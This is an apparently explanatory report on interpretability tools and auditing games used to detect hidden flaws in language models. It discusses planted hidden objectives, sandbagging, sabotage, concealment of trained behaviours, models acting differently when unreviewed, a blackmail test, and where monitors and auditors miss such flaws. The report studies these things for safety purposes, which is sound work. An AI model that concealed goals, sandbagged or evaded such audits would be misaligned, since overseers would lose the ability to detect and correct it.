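Faithfulness was not consistently associated with correctness. When one wrong and one right answer from the largest model were paired at random, the wrong answer had the less faithful final step about 63 percent of the time on questions that combine several facts. On both sets of math problems, the figure was about 44 percent, so the final steps of right answers tended to be slightly less faithful. These directions reversed when the researchers scored whole chains of thought. In every model and on every set of questions, less faithful final steps went with greater uncertainty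 about the answer.

Training for correct answers didn't make the written reasoning more faithful either. When Liu and colleagues trained a smaller model on its own correct solutions, its accuracy on one set of math problems rose from 75.7 to 78.2 percent, while average unfaithfulness rose from 17.3 to 19.8 percent. On a harder set, accuracy rose slightly and faithfulness stayed about the same.

These results come from fairly small models, and the measure relies on another model to judge which steps support which. Hint experiments might produce different results. Still, a company has no good reason to treat a high faithfulness score as a sign that its agent is usually right, or a high success rate as a sign that the agent's explanations are faithful.

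### Checking the steps before the agent acts

A company that mainly wants sound reasoning can check the written steps against the evidence. Some researchers do this by translating the argument into logic. In *Verify Before You Commit*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) leave the argument in ordinary language and have a language model audit it before the agent acts. They call a step "unfaithful" if the available evidence doesn't support it, which is closer to what this report calls unsound.

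The SAVER system has the agent write four versions of its reasoning, each under different instructions, such as starting from the evidence or from assumptions. It selects two that differ in structure. An auditor checks them for six kinds of fault, including missing assumptions, circular arguments and contradictions, and specifies what would fix each one. The agent rewrites only the faulty steps, and the audit repeats up to ten times. In one example, the agent had to find how many seats an arena has. It guessed 3,700 from a range of 3,500 to 4,000, the auditor rejected the guess, and the agent replaced it with a figure from a source.

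The main measure is the share of steps that lack support. Suppose the invoice agent's reasoning has four steps: the ledger shows no payment for 1041-R, the invoice is a new debt, the amount is under the limit, and the account is on the list. The email contradicts the second, so the share is:

**1 / 4 = 25 percent**

On questions that require facts from several documents, the auditor flagged 9.12 percent of SAVER's steps, compared with 27.36 percent for ordinary chain of thought from the same model, Llama-3.1-8B. SAVER also answered more questions correctly, 43.7 percent compared with 38.3 percent.

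The first comparison is biased toward SAVER, because SAVER rewrites its reasoning until the audit finds no more faults, and the researchers then score it with the same audit. Scores from human reviewers or an unrelated auditor would have been stronger evidence. The repairs don't explain the better answers. When Yuan and colleagues switched the repairs off, the share of flagged steps rose to 37.63 percent, but the system got 44.0 percent of the questions right. The gain in accuracy probably came from writing several versions and choosing among them.

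Such a check could still be useful before a payment. The auditor would compare "1041-R is a new debt" with the email, and software could hold the money until the agent had dealt with the contradiction. But even an auditor that read the email correctly would approve the agent that reacted to the "-R", because everything that agent wrote was true and supported by the email.

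## Experiments on a model's internal computation

The engineer had to guess that the invoice number was the detail to change to expose the agent that reacted to the "-R". A model's activations can suggest which details to test. Some methods of studying activations show only that a piece of information is present, others show that the model uses it, and a few trace part of the computation from the input to the answer.

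### Probes

Probes, the simple classifiers that researchers used to look for evaluation awareness, can look for other information in the activations too. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the invoice agent's model registers that an email announces a replacement invoice. She collects 1,000 emails that do and 1,000 that don't, runs the model on each, and records the activation h at the end of the email. A standard algorithm then looks for a list of weights w and a constant b that make the following sum positive for replacement emails and negative for the others:

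**w · h + b**

Here w · h means multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding the results. If the probe sorts 95 percent of new emails correctly, the activations contain information that distinguishes the two groups.

As with evaluation awareness, that something may be incidental, such as the length of the emails, and the model may not use it. A tiny network shows how a model can ignore what a probe finds:

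**h₁ = x₁, h₂ = x₂, y = 3h₁ + 0h₂**

A probe on h₂ recovers x₂ perfectly, but the output y never depends on it. The invoice agent could likewise represent the replacement internally and still pay the invoice.

Probes can also stop working as a model changes. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that the accuracy of probes fitted to a model still in training fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps. The model still encoded the information but in a different way, and a fixed correction to the activations made the old probes work again. A company that relies on a probe has to recheck it whenever the model changes.

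### Changing an activation

To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes. In one common method, activation patching, they run the model twice and copy an activation from one run into the other. Suppose the invoice agent usually holds 1041-R when the email says that it replaces 1041 (run A) and usually pays when that sentence is missing (run B). The engineer repeats run B but copies in one activation from run A. If p is the probability that the agent holds the payment, the share of the sentence's effect that this activation carries is:

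**(p_patched − p_B) / (p_A − p_B)**

If the agent holds the payment 90 percent of the time in run A, 10 percent in run B and 70 percent in the patched run, patching recovers 60 of the 80 percentage points between A and B, or three-quarters. Someone still has to choose which two inputs to compare. For the agent that reacted to the "-R", the sentence made no difference, so the engineer would have had to compare two invoice numbers instead.

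In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) applied this method to an influence that models rarely mention. They gave two small open models accounts of personal conflicts and asked whether the writer of each account was in the wrong. In half the runs, the user suggested that the writer was. The suggestion reduced accuracy from 76.2 to 72.6 percent for a Gemma model and from 72.3 to 62.5 percent for a DeepSeek model. Of 500 answers from each model, 4 from Gemma and 113 from DeepSeek openly acknowledged the suggestion.

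They then held the written answer fixed and compared the model's next-word probabilities with and without the suggestion. Much of the influence passed through activations at the words of the question and at line breaks, spaces or punctuation marks, not at the words where the model discussed the case. A person reading the chain of thought would have no reason to examine a line break. Patching those activations in the original models confirmed that the influence passed through them. In one example, the patching made Gemma more likely to write that the author felt "guilt" after an apology and less likely to write "suspicious".

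A model can also use a representation for one task and not for another. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with "French". Claude then answered that the passage was in French and that the country's old currency was the franc, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. Someone who tested only the continuation would have concluded that the representation had no effect.

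### Sparse features

Patching shows where an influence passes, but not what the numbers stand for. An activation contains thousands of numbers, and a single one rarely corresponds to a single idea. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

**h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …, with nearly every f equal to 0**

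Each direction d is called a feature, and f is how strongly it is active. Training rewards the autoencoder for reconstructing h accurately from few features, but doesn't require the features to make sense to people. A person or a language model then labels each feature by reading the texts that activate it most. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a label can describe something that only tends to accompany the feature, and may then fail on different texts.

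As a control, Heap and colleagues (2025) applied the method to networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Features from these networks scored about as well on automated tests of interpretability as features from trained ones. The input texts contain patterns, and random weights preserve some of them. A sensible label for a feature is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned to use the concept.

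Another difficulty is the number of feature activations. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of them, many about grammar or word choice. The update describes an attempt to reduce this number by first averaging the activations over a whole message. In one test, a model had to name the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it and answered 95 instead of 88. The strongest ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged ones concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A judge preferred the averaged features as a complete description of a message 77 percent of the time, but they were worse at distinguishing one message from another.

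### Attribution graphs

A feature describes what is present at one point in the model's computation. An attribution graph links features into a path from the input to the answer for a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) builds such a graph by replacing parts of the model with a more readable network trained to imitate them. The features of this replacement network are the graph's nodes, and each edge shows how much one feature contributes to another.

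Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The route goes from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. To test it, the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, and Claude answered "Sacramento". The graph that shows this route describes the replacement network, which may differ from Claude, but the changed answer came from Claude itself, as Šekrst and Geld note, so the swap does test the explanation.

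The same research traced how Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path estimates the sum, and another works out its last digit. If the estimate is between 88 and 97 and the last digit is 5 (from 6 + 9 = 15), the sum must be 95. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, and learned to do arithmetic separately.

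Claude's explanation is unfaithful, but its method is sound within limits. Let r be the rough estimate and s the true sum. Two numbers with the same last digit differ by at least 10, so s is the closest number to r with the right last digit whenever:

**|r − s| < 5**

If the estimate were off by more than 5, an idealized version of this method would give an answer that is wrong by 10 or more but still has the correct last digit. The schoolbook method does not have this weakness. A tester who knows the mechanism can therefore look for this kind of mistake, which Claude's own explanation would not reveal.

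Graphs can also give reason to doubt a model's written reasoning. When Claude had to compute the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. When Claude was given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backward to find steps that would lead to that answer.

These graphs cover little of what a model does. In the paper that accompanied the 2025 announcement, the researchers reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, the graphs captured only a fraction of the computation. Understanding the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human work, and the invoice agent's ledger, emails and procedures would run to many thousands of words. As the experiments on "exclusive or" showed, a mechanism that fits may also not be the only one.

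### Turning activations into sentences

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) avoids much of this labor by describing an activation in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic and described it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). The method uses two modified copies of the model under study. The describing model receives an activation where it would normally receive a word, and writes four or five short passages about it. The rebuilding model reads only those passages and tries to reproduce the original activation.

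Nobody has a correct description of an activation to train on, so the researchers score each description by how well the rebuilding model can work from it. If h is the original activation and ĥ the rebuilt one, training tries to minimize the average of:

**‖h − ĥ‖²**

This is the squared distance between the two lists of numbers. The researchers compare this average, L, with V, the average error from always guessing the mean activation:

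**share of variation explained = 1 − L/V**

A share of 0 means that the descriptions are useless for rebuilding, and 1 means that they allow a perfect copy.

At first, unmodified copies of the model produced nonsense, because they had never met an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read many snippets of text and write what a model might be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained the describing model to produce these summaries from activations and the rebuilding model to do the reverse, which brought the share explained to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning followed:

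1. The describing model writes several descriptions of one activation.
2. The rebuilding model makes an activation from each.
3. An algorithm reinforces the descriptions with the smallest errors and adjusts the rebuilding model to make its errors smaller.

A penalty keeps the describing model close to its earlier writing style. Without the initial summaries, some early runs began producing garbled text while their scores improved. The finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

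### What Anthropic's checks found

The descriptions that NLAs produce became more informative during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured this on five kinds of question with known answers, such as what a text was about. Some gains were small, such as the rise from 83 to 86 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 on classification questions. A model that read the original text would probably do well on all of these questions, so the scores are better for comparing NLAs with each other than for showing that NLAs reveal anything new.

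The researchers also tested whether the describing model passes information in a code that people can't read. Rewording the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The strongest checks were causal. Claude had to complete a couplet whose first line ends "had to grab it", and at the line break the NLA's description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words, and had the rebuilding model produce an activation from each version. They then added the difference between the two, Δ, to Claude's own activation:

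**h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖**

The number α sets the strength of the change. When α was large enough, Claude stopped ending the poem with "rabbit", and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The change worked about half the time, and some of the verses were odd.

In the couplet experiment, the edit contained the word that later appeared. A second experiment avoided this. The researchers asked Claude for a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and added the resulting difference to the activation at one point in the prompt, Claude gave odd numbers much more often. Changing the activation randomly had less effect.

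Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the NLA captured what Claude believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the altered state influenced the choice, but argue that the state could equally be a belief, a representation of the instructions, or a tendency toward a certain output, since all three would respond to the edit in the same way. The behavior also depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

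NLAs have also helped to find faults. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions repeatedly mentioned the user's supposed native language well before Claude began writing in it, and in one case before anything in the message suggested Russian. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples. Separately, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer while reading the question, and an attribution graph supported this.

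### Signs that a model suspects a test

An NLA found signs of evaluation awareness in 16 percent of destructive-coding tests. Anthropic reports rates of 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, and below 1 percent in a sample of real conversations. Researchers picked 50 random points in each of Claude's responses and counted a response as showing awareness if the NLA's description at any of those points referred to a test. The rate was above 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 Claude never mentioned a test in writing.

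Nobody can directly observe whether Claude suspected it was being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked how the NLA's figures changed under conditions that should raise or lower suspicion. They compared tests with real use, rewrote test prompts to sound more natural, and pushed Claude's activations toward or away from those produced by a statement that it was being tested. The figures generally moved in the expected direction.

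This is good evidence that the NLA detects something that distinguishes tests from real use. Šekrst and Geld object that the NLA could be detecting the prompts' artificial style or the benchmark format, which the same changes would also affect. This matters to a company because a model that registers an unnatural prompt might behave as usual, but one that has concluded that nobody will lose money might behave differently. The percentages also are not probabilities that Claude believes it is being tested, since they would be higher if they were based on 100 points per response instead of 50, even if nothing about Claude had changed.

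### Why a good reconstruction can contain false sentences

NLAs can invent details, which researchers call confabulations. Given a passage on Korean historical records, an NLA named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. For Claude Opus 4.6, the text supported 64 percent of the NLA's claims about general themes but 24 percent of its claims about details. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes and trust a claim more if it recurs at neighboring points in the text.

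The training objective permits such errors. Suppose a description of the invoice agent reads: "The email concerns a corrected invoice, and the model is deciding to treat it as a new debt." If the first half is enough to rebuild the activation, changing the second half to "and the model is deciding to ask a manager" would not make the reconstruction worse. Šekrst and Geld conclude that a good reconstruction shows that a description picks out the right activation, but not that it correctly explains what the activation does.

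Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But the trend was noisy, and they tested only claims about the text, not claims about the model's reasoning, which is what a company would most want to know about.

Dingeto tested individual claims more strictly, using an NLA that Anthropic had released for a small open model. Dingeto replaced each of 1,517 specific claims with a false alternative, and only about 2 percent of the changes noticeably affected the reconstruction. The true share is probably higher, because the test often missed information that was known to be there. Still, the reconstruction held up when the text was paraphrased and failed when the main content words were removed, so it seems to depend on the general subject. In artificial tasks where every fact was known, Dingeto also found private codes,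 which are false wording that the reconstructing model relied on. Most of this reliance disappeared when a separately trained model did the reconstruction.

The objective can also fail to reward a true statement. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, imagine an activation that is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The statement "it is horizontal" rules out two directions but gets no reward, because it doesn't change the best single guess. That guess depends only on the average, and left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do.

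Lek and colleagues also found that, in four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, the source text contradicted or failed to support between 76 and 93 percent of the descriptions' claims. For example, one passage gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell". The descriptions were still useful, because a reader who saw only them could pick out the true continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time.

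Anthropic reported that the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training. But when Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, false claims became more common as reconstruction improved. They also tried a different objective, where the rebuilding model uses the description to remove noise from a copy of the activation. This kept most of the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth of false claims.

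### Starting from false descriptions

Training begins with Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking, so the finished descriptions might only repeat those guesses. Lek and colleagues cite an independent experiment that tested this on a small open model by corrupting the guesses.

In one version, every guess ended with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. That sentence disappeared within the first 100 of about 780 reinforcement learning steps. Descriptions have a length limit, and a sentence that is the same for every activation uses space without helping to reconstruct any of them. When Claude instead wrote a love of Carthage into its guesses, nearly all of that disappeared too.

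In another version, Claude wrote guesses that were related to the text but false. This produced a very different result:

| Starting descriptions | Variation explained after training | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | Plausible claims after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's ordinary guesses | 70% | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false guesses | 68% | 0.08% | 0.7% |

A claim counted as plausible if it was true of the text. The two NLAs rebuilt activations almost equally well, although one was about ten times as likely as the other to make a true claim. Evidently, a false statement can be as useful as a true one for rebuilding activations if it varies systematically with the text. Claude also tended to quote the last word of each text correctly even when everything else was false, and that word may have supplied much of the information used to rebuild the activations.

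The model was small and the training data limited, and Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 makes true claims much more often. But that NLA explains less of the variation, about 61 percent, so the NLA with the higher reconstruction score isn't necessarily the more truthful one. Im and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they trained one module to imitate the activations that a changed prompt would produce and another to imitate the model's word choices. The first module matched the activations better but reproduced less of the change in behavior.

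### Using the tools to predict behavior

False details would matter less if the descriptions still helped people understand why a model acted as it did. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using unexpected behaviors from realistic conversations. In one, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a function called randomNum(max, min) and gave the wrong range for its output in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had caused the error.

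The researchers collected many such cases, then showed a stronger model a transcript and a proposed edit and asked whether the edit would change the behavior. Some versions of this predictor also had access to NLAs, sparse features, or models trained to answer questions about activations. None of these tools improved its predictions. The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behavior, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behavior.

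Similar tools had helped investigators find flaws that researchers planted in models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted flaw often appears as a concept unrelated to the conversation, whereas an ordinary mistake usually has a cause that is already in the prompt. For example, the names "max" and "min" are visible in the prompt, and the hard part is knowing that they matter. Karvonen and colleagues also found that Claude could guess the causes in Anthropic's published NLA cases, including the mismatched training data, from a description of the behavior alone.

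The predictor could read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The test is therefore not evidence against patching or steering. Every behavior tested also had a cause that somebody could find by editing the prompt, which may not be true of a suspicion that the model never expresses. But Karvonen and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic and helped develop NLAs, regard failure on cases with a known answer as a bad sign for cases without one.

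### How much reliability to expect

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", a passage quoted in the essay *Tracing Thought in Language Models*. He set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. Neel Nanda, who leads the language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied the next month that interpretability was unlikely to become a reliable way to find deceptive AI, but could be one of several safeguards.

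In December 2025, Nanda's team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It would instead choose practical safety problems, try simple methods first and judge its progress by performance on measurable tasks. Under this "pragmatic" approach, a tool doesn't have to give a full account of how a model reasons, but it does have to work better than easier alternatives, such as reading the chain of thought or asking the model a question.

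By 2026, researchers at both companies were describing their tools as useful but fallible. In his commentary on the method behind the Spanish experiment, Nanda calls the evidence for an internal working memory compelling and expects to use the method when auditing Google's Gemini models. But he expects it to produce many false positives, to miss important things, and to be useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses. He adds that "basically no existing interpretability technique" reliably flags everything that matters. Anthropic likewise tries to confirm an NLA's output by other means before fully trusting it.

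Researchers still disagree about how far the tools can improve. Amodei's side can cite the field's quick progress from features for single words to descriptions of whole situations. The results from Karvonen, Dingeto and Lek favor Nanda's view for now, because they show that more readable output has not brought dependable causal explanations. Šekrst and Geld raise a problem that better engineering may not solve. Researchers can check an NLA's account of a rhyme by intervening, but there may be no independent fact against which to check its account of a deployed model's hidden goal.

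### Finding a fault and finding nothing

Suppose an engineer patches the activations at the characters "-R" and the invoice agent switches from holding a payment to making it. That is strong evidence of a faulty mechanism, and she can act on it without understanding the rest of the network. If she examines 50 points in the transcript and finds nothing wrong, there may still be a fault at another point, in another layer, or in a form her tool can't detect.

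Such misses occurred in one of Anthropic's tests, where Claude had the opportunity to blackmail an engineer and sometimes wrote openly that it suspected a test. The NLA detected this suspicion less often than reading the text did. Most of the 50 random points fell elsewhere in the response, and even the descriptions right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it.

A calculation shows how unequal the two results are. Assume that 20 percent of agents of some kind have a serious fault in how they decide. The effect of an examination then depends on how often it detects a real fault and how often it raises a false alarm:

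| Detects real faults | False alarms | Chance of a fault if it finds one | Chance of a fault if it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2% | 79% | 15% |
| 30% | 20% | 27% | 18% |
| 95% | 2% | 92% | 1% |

The method in the first row resembles a narrow search confirmed by interventions. A positive result is nearly decisive, but a negative one lowers the chance of a fault only from 20 to 15 percent. The method in the second row resembles an unconfirmed reading of NLA descriptions, and its result barely changes the estimate either way. Only a method like the one in the last row could show that an agent is probably free of such faults. To find out which row a real method matches, researchers need to test it on models whose faults they already know.

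## Audits of models with planted flaws

Suppose the invoice company hires auditors to examine its agent, and they report no serious fault. If the agent runs on an ordinary model, nobody can tell whether the report is right, because nobody has a list of the agent's real faults to compare it with. Researchers address this problem by training a fault into a model and asking other people, or an automated agent, to find it. They can then count how often an auditing method finds the planted fault. If they also include models without one, they can count false alarms.

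### How an auditing game works

In an auditing game, a red team trains a model to have a hidden aim or habit, and often to deny having it. A blue team then investigates the model without knowing how the red team trained it.

Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. The rules in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) prevented the blue team from winning by accusing every model. To win, the team had to be at least 90 percent confident about every sandbagging model and at most 50 percent confident about every benign one. It also had to back each accusation with evidence that scored at least 4 out of 7 for legibility. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of ten detection methods reliably identified the sandbagging models, including prompting the models, examining their activations and training them further.

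### Anthropic's 2025 game

In the best-known auditing game, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective concerning reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the two stages of training that planted this flaw. The model first learned from invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, but others were dangerous, such as a preference against telling people to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal that it was doing so.

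Auditors could easily notice the chocolate, but to win they had to find the single motive behind all the odd behaviors. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams did so.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that earlier successes at this task depended on access to the training data. An automated auditor could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but not with one trained on text that left out the invented documents. The autoencoder may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search for documents that described the flaw. Such a search would be little use to the invoice company, which doesn't have its model's training data. Even if it did, the data might contain no document that describes the agent's fault.

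### Finding the motive without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game to test NLAs, which turn activations into text. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it had no knowledge of the original game. They trained the NLA, and a sparse autoencoder for comparison, only on generic text. Anthropic reports that auditors with the NLA found the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3 percent for auditors without the NLA, even when they had other interpretability tools.

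In a typical success, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and ran the NLA on the response. Some of the NLA's descriptions referred to the behavior as a known bias of reward models. The NLA helped auditors connect the odd behaviors to a common cause, but it didn't help them find significantly more of those behaviors.

The researchers trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias, guidance that an auditor of an unfamiliar model would lack. Output from NLAs trained at a later layer often mentioned individual preferences but never reward models. The success rate is also low, at 13 percent per attempt. Ten independent attempts would include at least one success about 75 percent of the time, but somebody would still have to recognize the correct report among the wrong ones.

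### Fifty-six models instead of one

A method that works on one flawed model may fail on another. AuditBench therefore contains 56 models, all based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, with 14 different hidden behaviors. One model always flatters the user, another subtly favors Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another writes programs that pass the tests without solving the problem.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviors in two ways, using either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents describing the behavior. They then trained the models not to admit the behavior. The milder training used only examples of the model hiding the behavior, while the stricter training also penalized admitting it. Combining these options produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

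The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool and made ten guesses each time. An attempt succeeded if any of the ten guesses was right:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Gives the model many unfinished texts to continue | 58.0% |
| Has the model write the user's messages in many conversations | 53.2% |
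| Supplies the opening words of many of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Provides summaries of 50 conversations held by an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Shifts the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use a second model to write up to 100 varied inputs at a time, without examining the internals of the model being audited. They work partly because a model trained to hide something when acting as an assistant may reveal it when writing other text. For example, some models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When made to write the user's messages, these models invented users who worked at Anthropic. The auditor followed this clue and identified the behavior in 29 of 32 attempts on the models with the milder training.

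Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. On models with the stricter training, the tools lowered it by about 4 percentage points.

The auditors' success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3 percent on the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had the stricter training. In the hardest group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

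Shenoy and colleagues later gave hundreds of models known habits, then trained a single add-on, called an introspection adapter, that makes such models describe what they have learned. Auditors with this tool succeeded on 59 percent of AuditBench attempts. Shenoy and colleagues put the next-best method at 53 percent, but Sheshadri and colleagues reported 58.0 percent for unfinished texts, which suggests that the lead is very small. On a replica of Anthropic's 2025 model, the adapter revealed 16 of the 52 preferences but never the motive behind them.

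### Good tools that don't help the auditor

A tool can produce good evidence without making an audit more successful, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One reason for the gap is that auditors underuse their tools. When Haiku, acting as the auditor, had to write the unfinished texts it could give the model, it never gave the model any in two-thirds of its attempts. It found only about 15 percent of the behaviors that the automated version of the tool reliably exposed.

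Other tools distracted the auditor. After reading the automated tester's summaries, Haiku questioned the model about a third as often as without them, and it often pursued ideas from them, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behavior. Shifting activations toward honesty led models to claim faults they didn't have.

The auditor, Haiku, also misread good evidence. For the model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder found features about the format of competition problems. Haiku responded by asking general coding questions instead of checking whether the model's programs really worked.

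Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that even access to extra training data could make auditors less successful. Their auditors did better with only the first-stage data, which contained the invented study, than with data from both stages. When given both, they mostly searched the later data, where they expected a fault to originate. Haiku 4.5 is far weaker than today's leading models, so a newer auditor might choose and use its tools better.

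### False alarms

AuditBench's success rates don't measure false alarms. Every model has a planted behavior, the auditor knows there is something to find, and nine wrong guesses don't lower its score. In a real audit, the model may have no flaw.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and used two benign versions for comparison. An automated tester produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human auditor had two hours to identify the saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97 percent for each saboteur and below 50 percent for each benign model.

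Five models, three saboteurs and two benign, are too few for a reliable error rate. A method that wrongly flags 78 percent of benign models would still have about a 5 percent chance (0.22²) of clearing both benign ones. Catching all three saboteurs rules out only detection rates below about 37 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

The human auditor was essential because the automated tester's overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Evidence in individual transcripts got lost among thousands of others, and the auditor found it by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

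Even the benign models had faults. One of them, acting as a monitor, gave a clearly false and misleading report. A "clean" model in these experiments is one without a planted flaw, so a result counted as a false alarm may reflect a real fault that nobody knew about.

Shenoy and colleagues' adapter reported sandbagging in 33.0 percent of responses from two models that sandbagged, and in 15.8 percent of responses from AuditBench models, which have other flaws. A single report of sandbagging is therefore weak evidence. An auditor could easily distinguish the two rates with several hundred responses, but would also need to know how much the rate varies among models that don't sandbag.

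### What a clean report is worth

Suppose that 10 percent of agents have a serious flaw, and that an audit detects 60 percent of flawed agents but also raises an alarm about 10 percent of sound ones. Among 1,000 agents, the results would be:

| | Alarm | Clean report |
|---|---|---|
| 100 flawed agents | 60 | 40 |
| 900 sound agents | 90 | 810 |

The probability of a flaw after each result is therefore:

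**after an alarm: 60 / (60 + 90) = 40 percent**

**after a clean report: 40 / (40 + 810) ≈ 4.7 percent**

Most alarms are false, but an alarm is still a good reason to investigate further. A clean report cuts the estimated chance of a flaw by about half, which may be enough for an agent that orders stationery but not for one that controls the company's main account.

The detection rate of 60 percent is close to the best results on AuditBench, while the other two figures are assumptions. If the audit detected 22 percent of flaws, the average for AuditBench's hardest group, a clean report would lower the risk only from 10 to 8.8 percent. The audit would have to detect about 92 percent of flaws to bring the risk below 1 percent.

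A second audit with the same error rates could lower the risk from 4.7 to about 2.1 percent if its errors were independent of the first audit's. But AuditBench's hardest models were hard to audit with every tool, so two audits could easily miss the same flaw.

### From planted flaws to natural ones

These detection rates may not apply to flaws that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model on one narrow behavior changes a small, readable part of its activations, which may make the behavior easier to find than a natural flaw. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted flaws also tend to stand out because they have little to do with the conversation. But AuditBench's models were also trained to conceal their flaws, so a natural flaw may be easier to find if nothing in training taught the model to hide it.

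Real audits give reason for caution. After several serious incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" about misalignment that severe.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested one method on both kinds of flaw. They train a model on obvious examples of a suspected behavior but adjust only a small, random share of its trainable numbers. A model that already has the behavior in some situations should learn to show it everywhere more easily than one that doesn't. If e(p) is how strongly the model shows the behavior after they adjust a share p, the measure is:

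**R = e(p) / e(1)**

A value near 1 means that adjusting a few numbers worked almost as well as adjusting all of them.

Kane and colleagues trained five small models to misbehave only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the replies. Each had a matching model that always behaved well. Ten kinds of attack, such as supplying the start of a reply, couldn't distinguish the flawed models from their matches, but the new method distinguished them in all five pairs.

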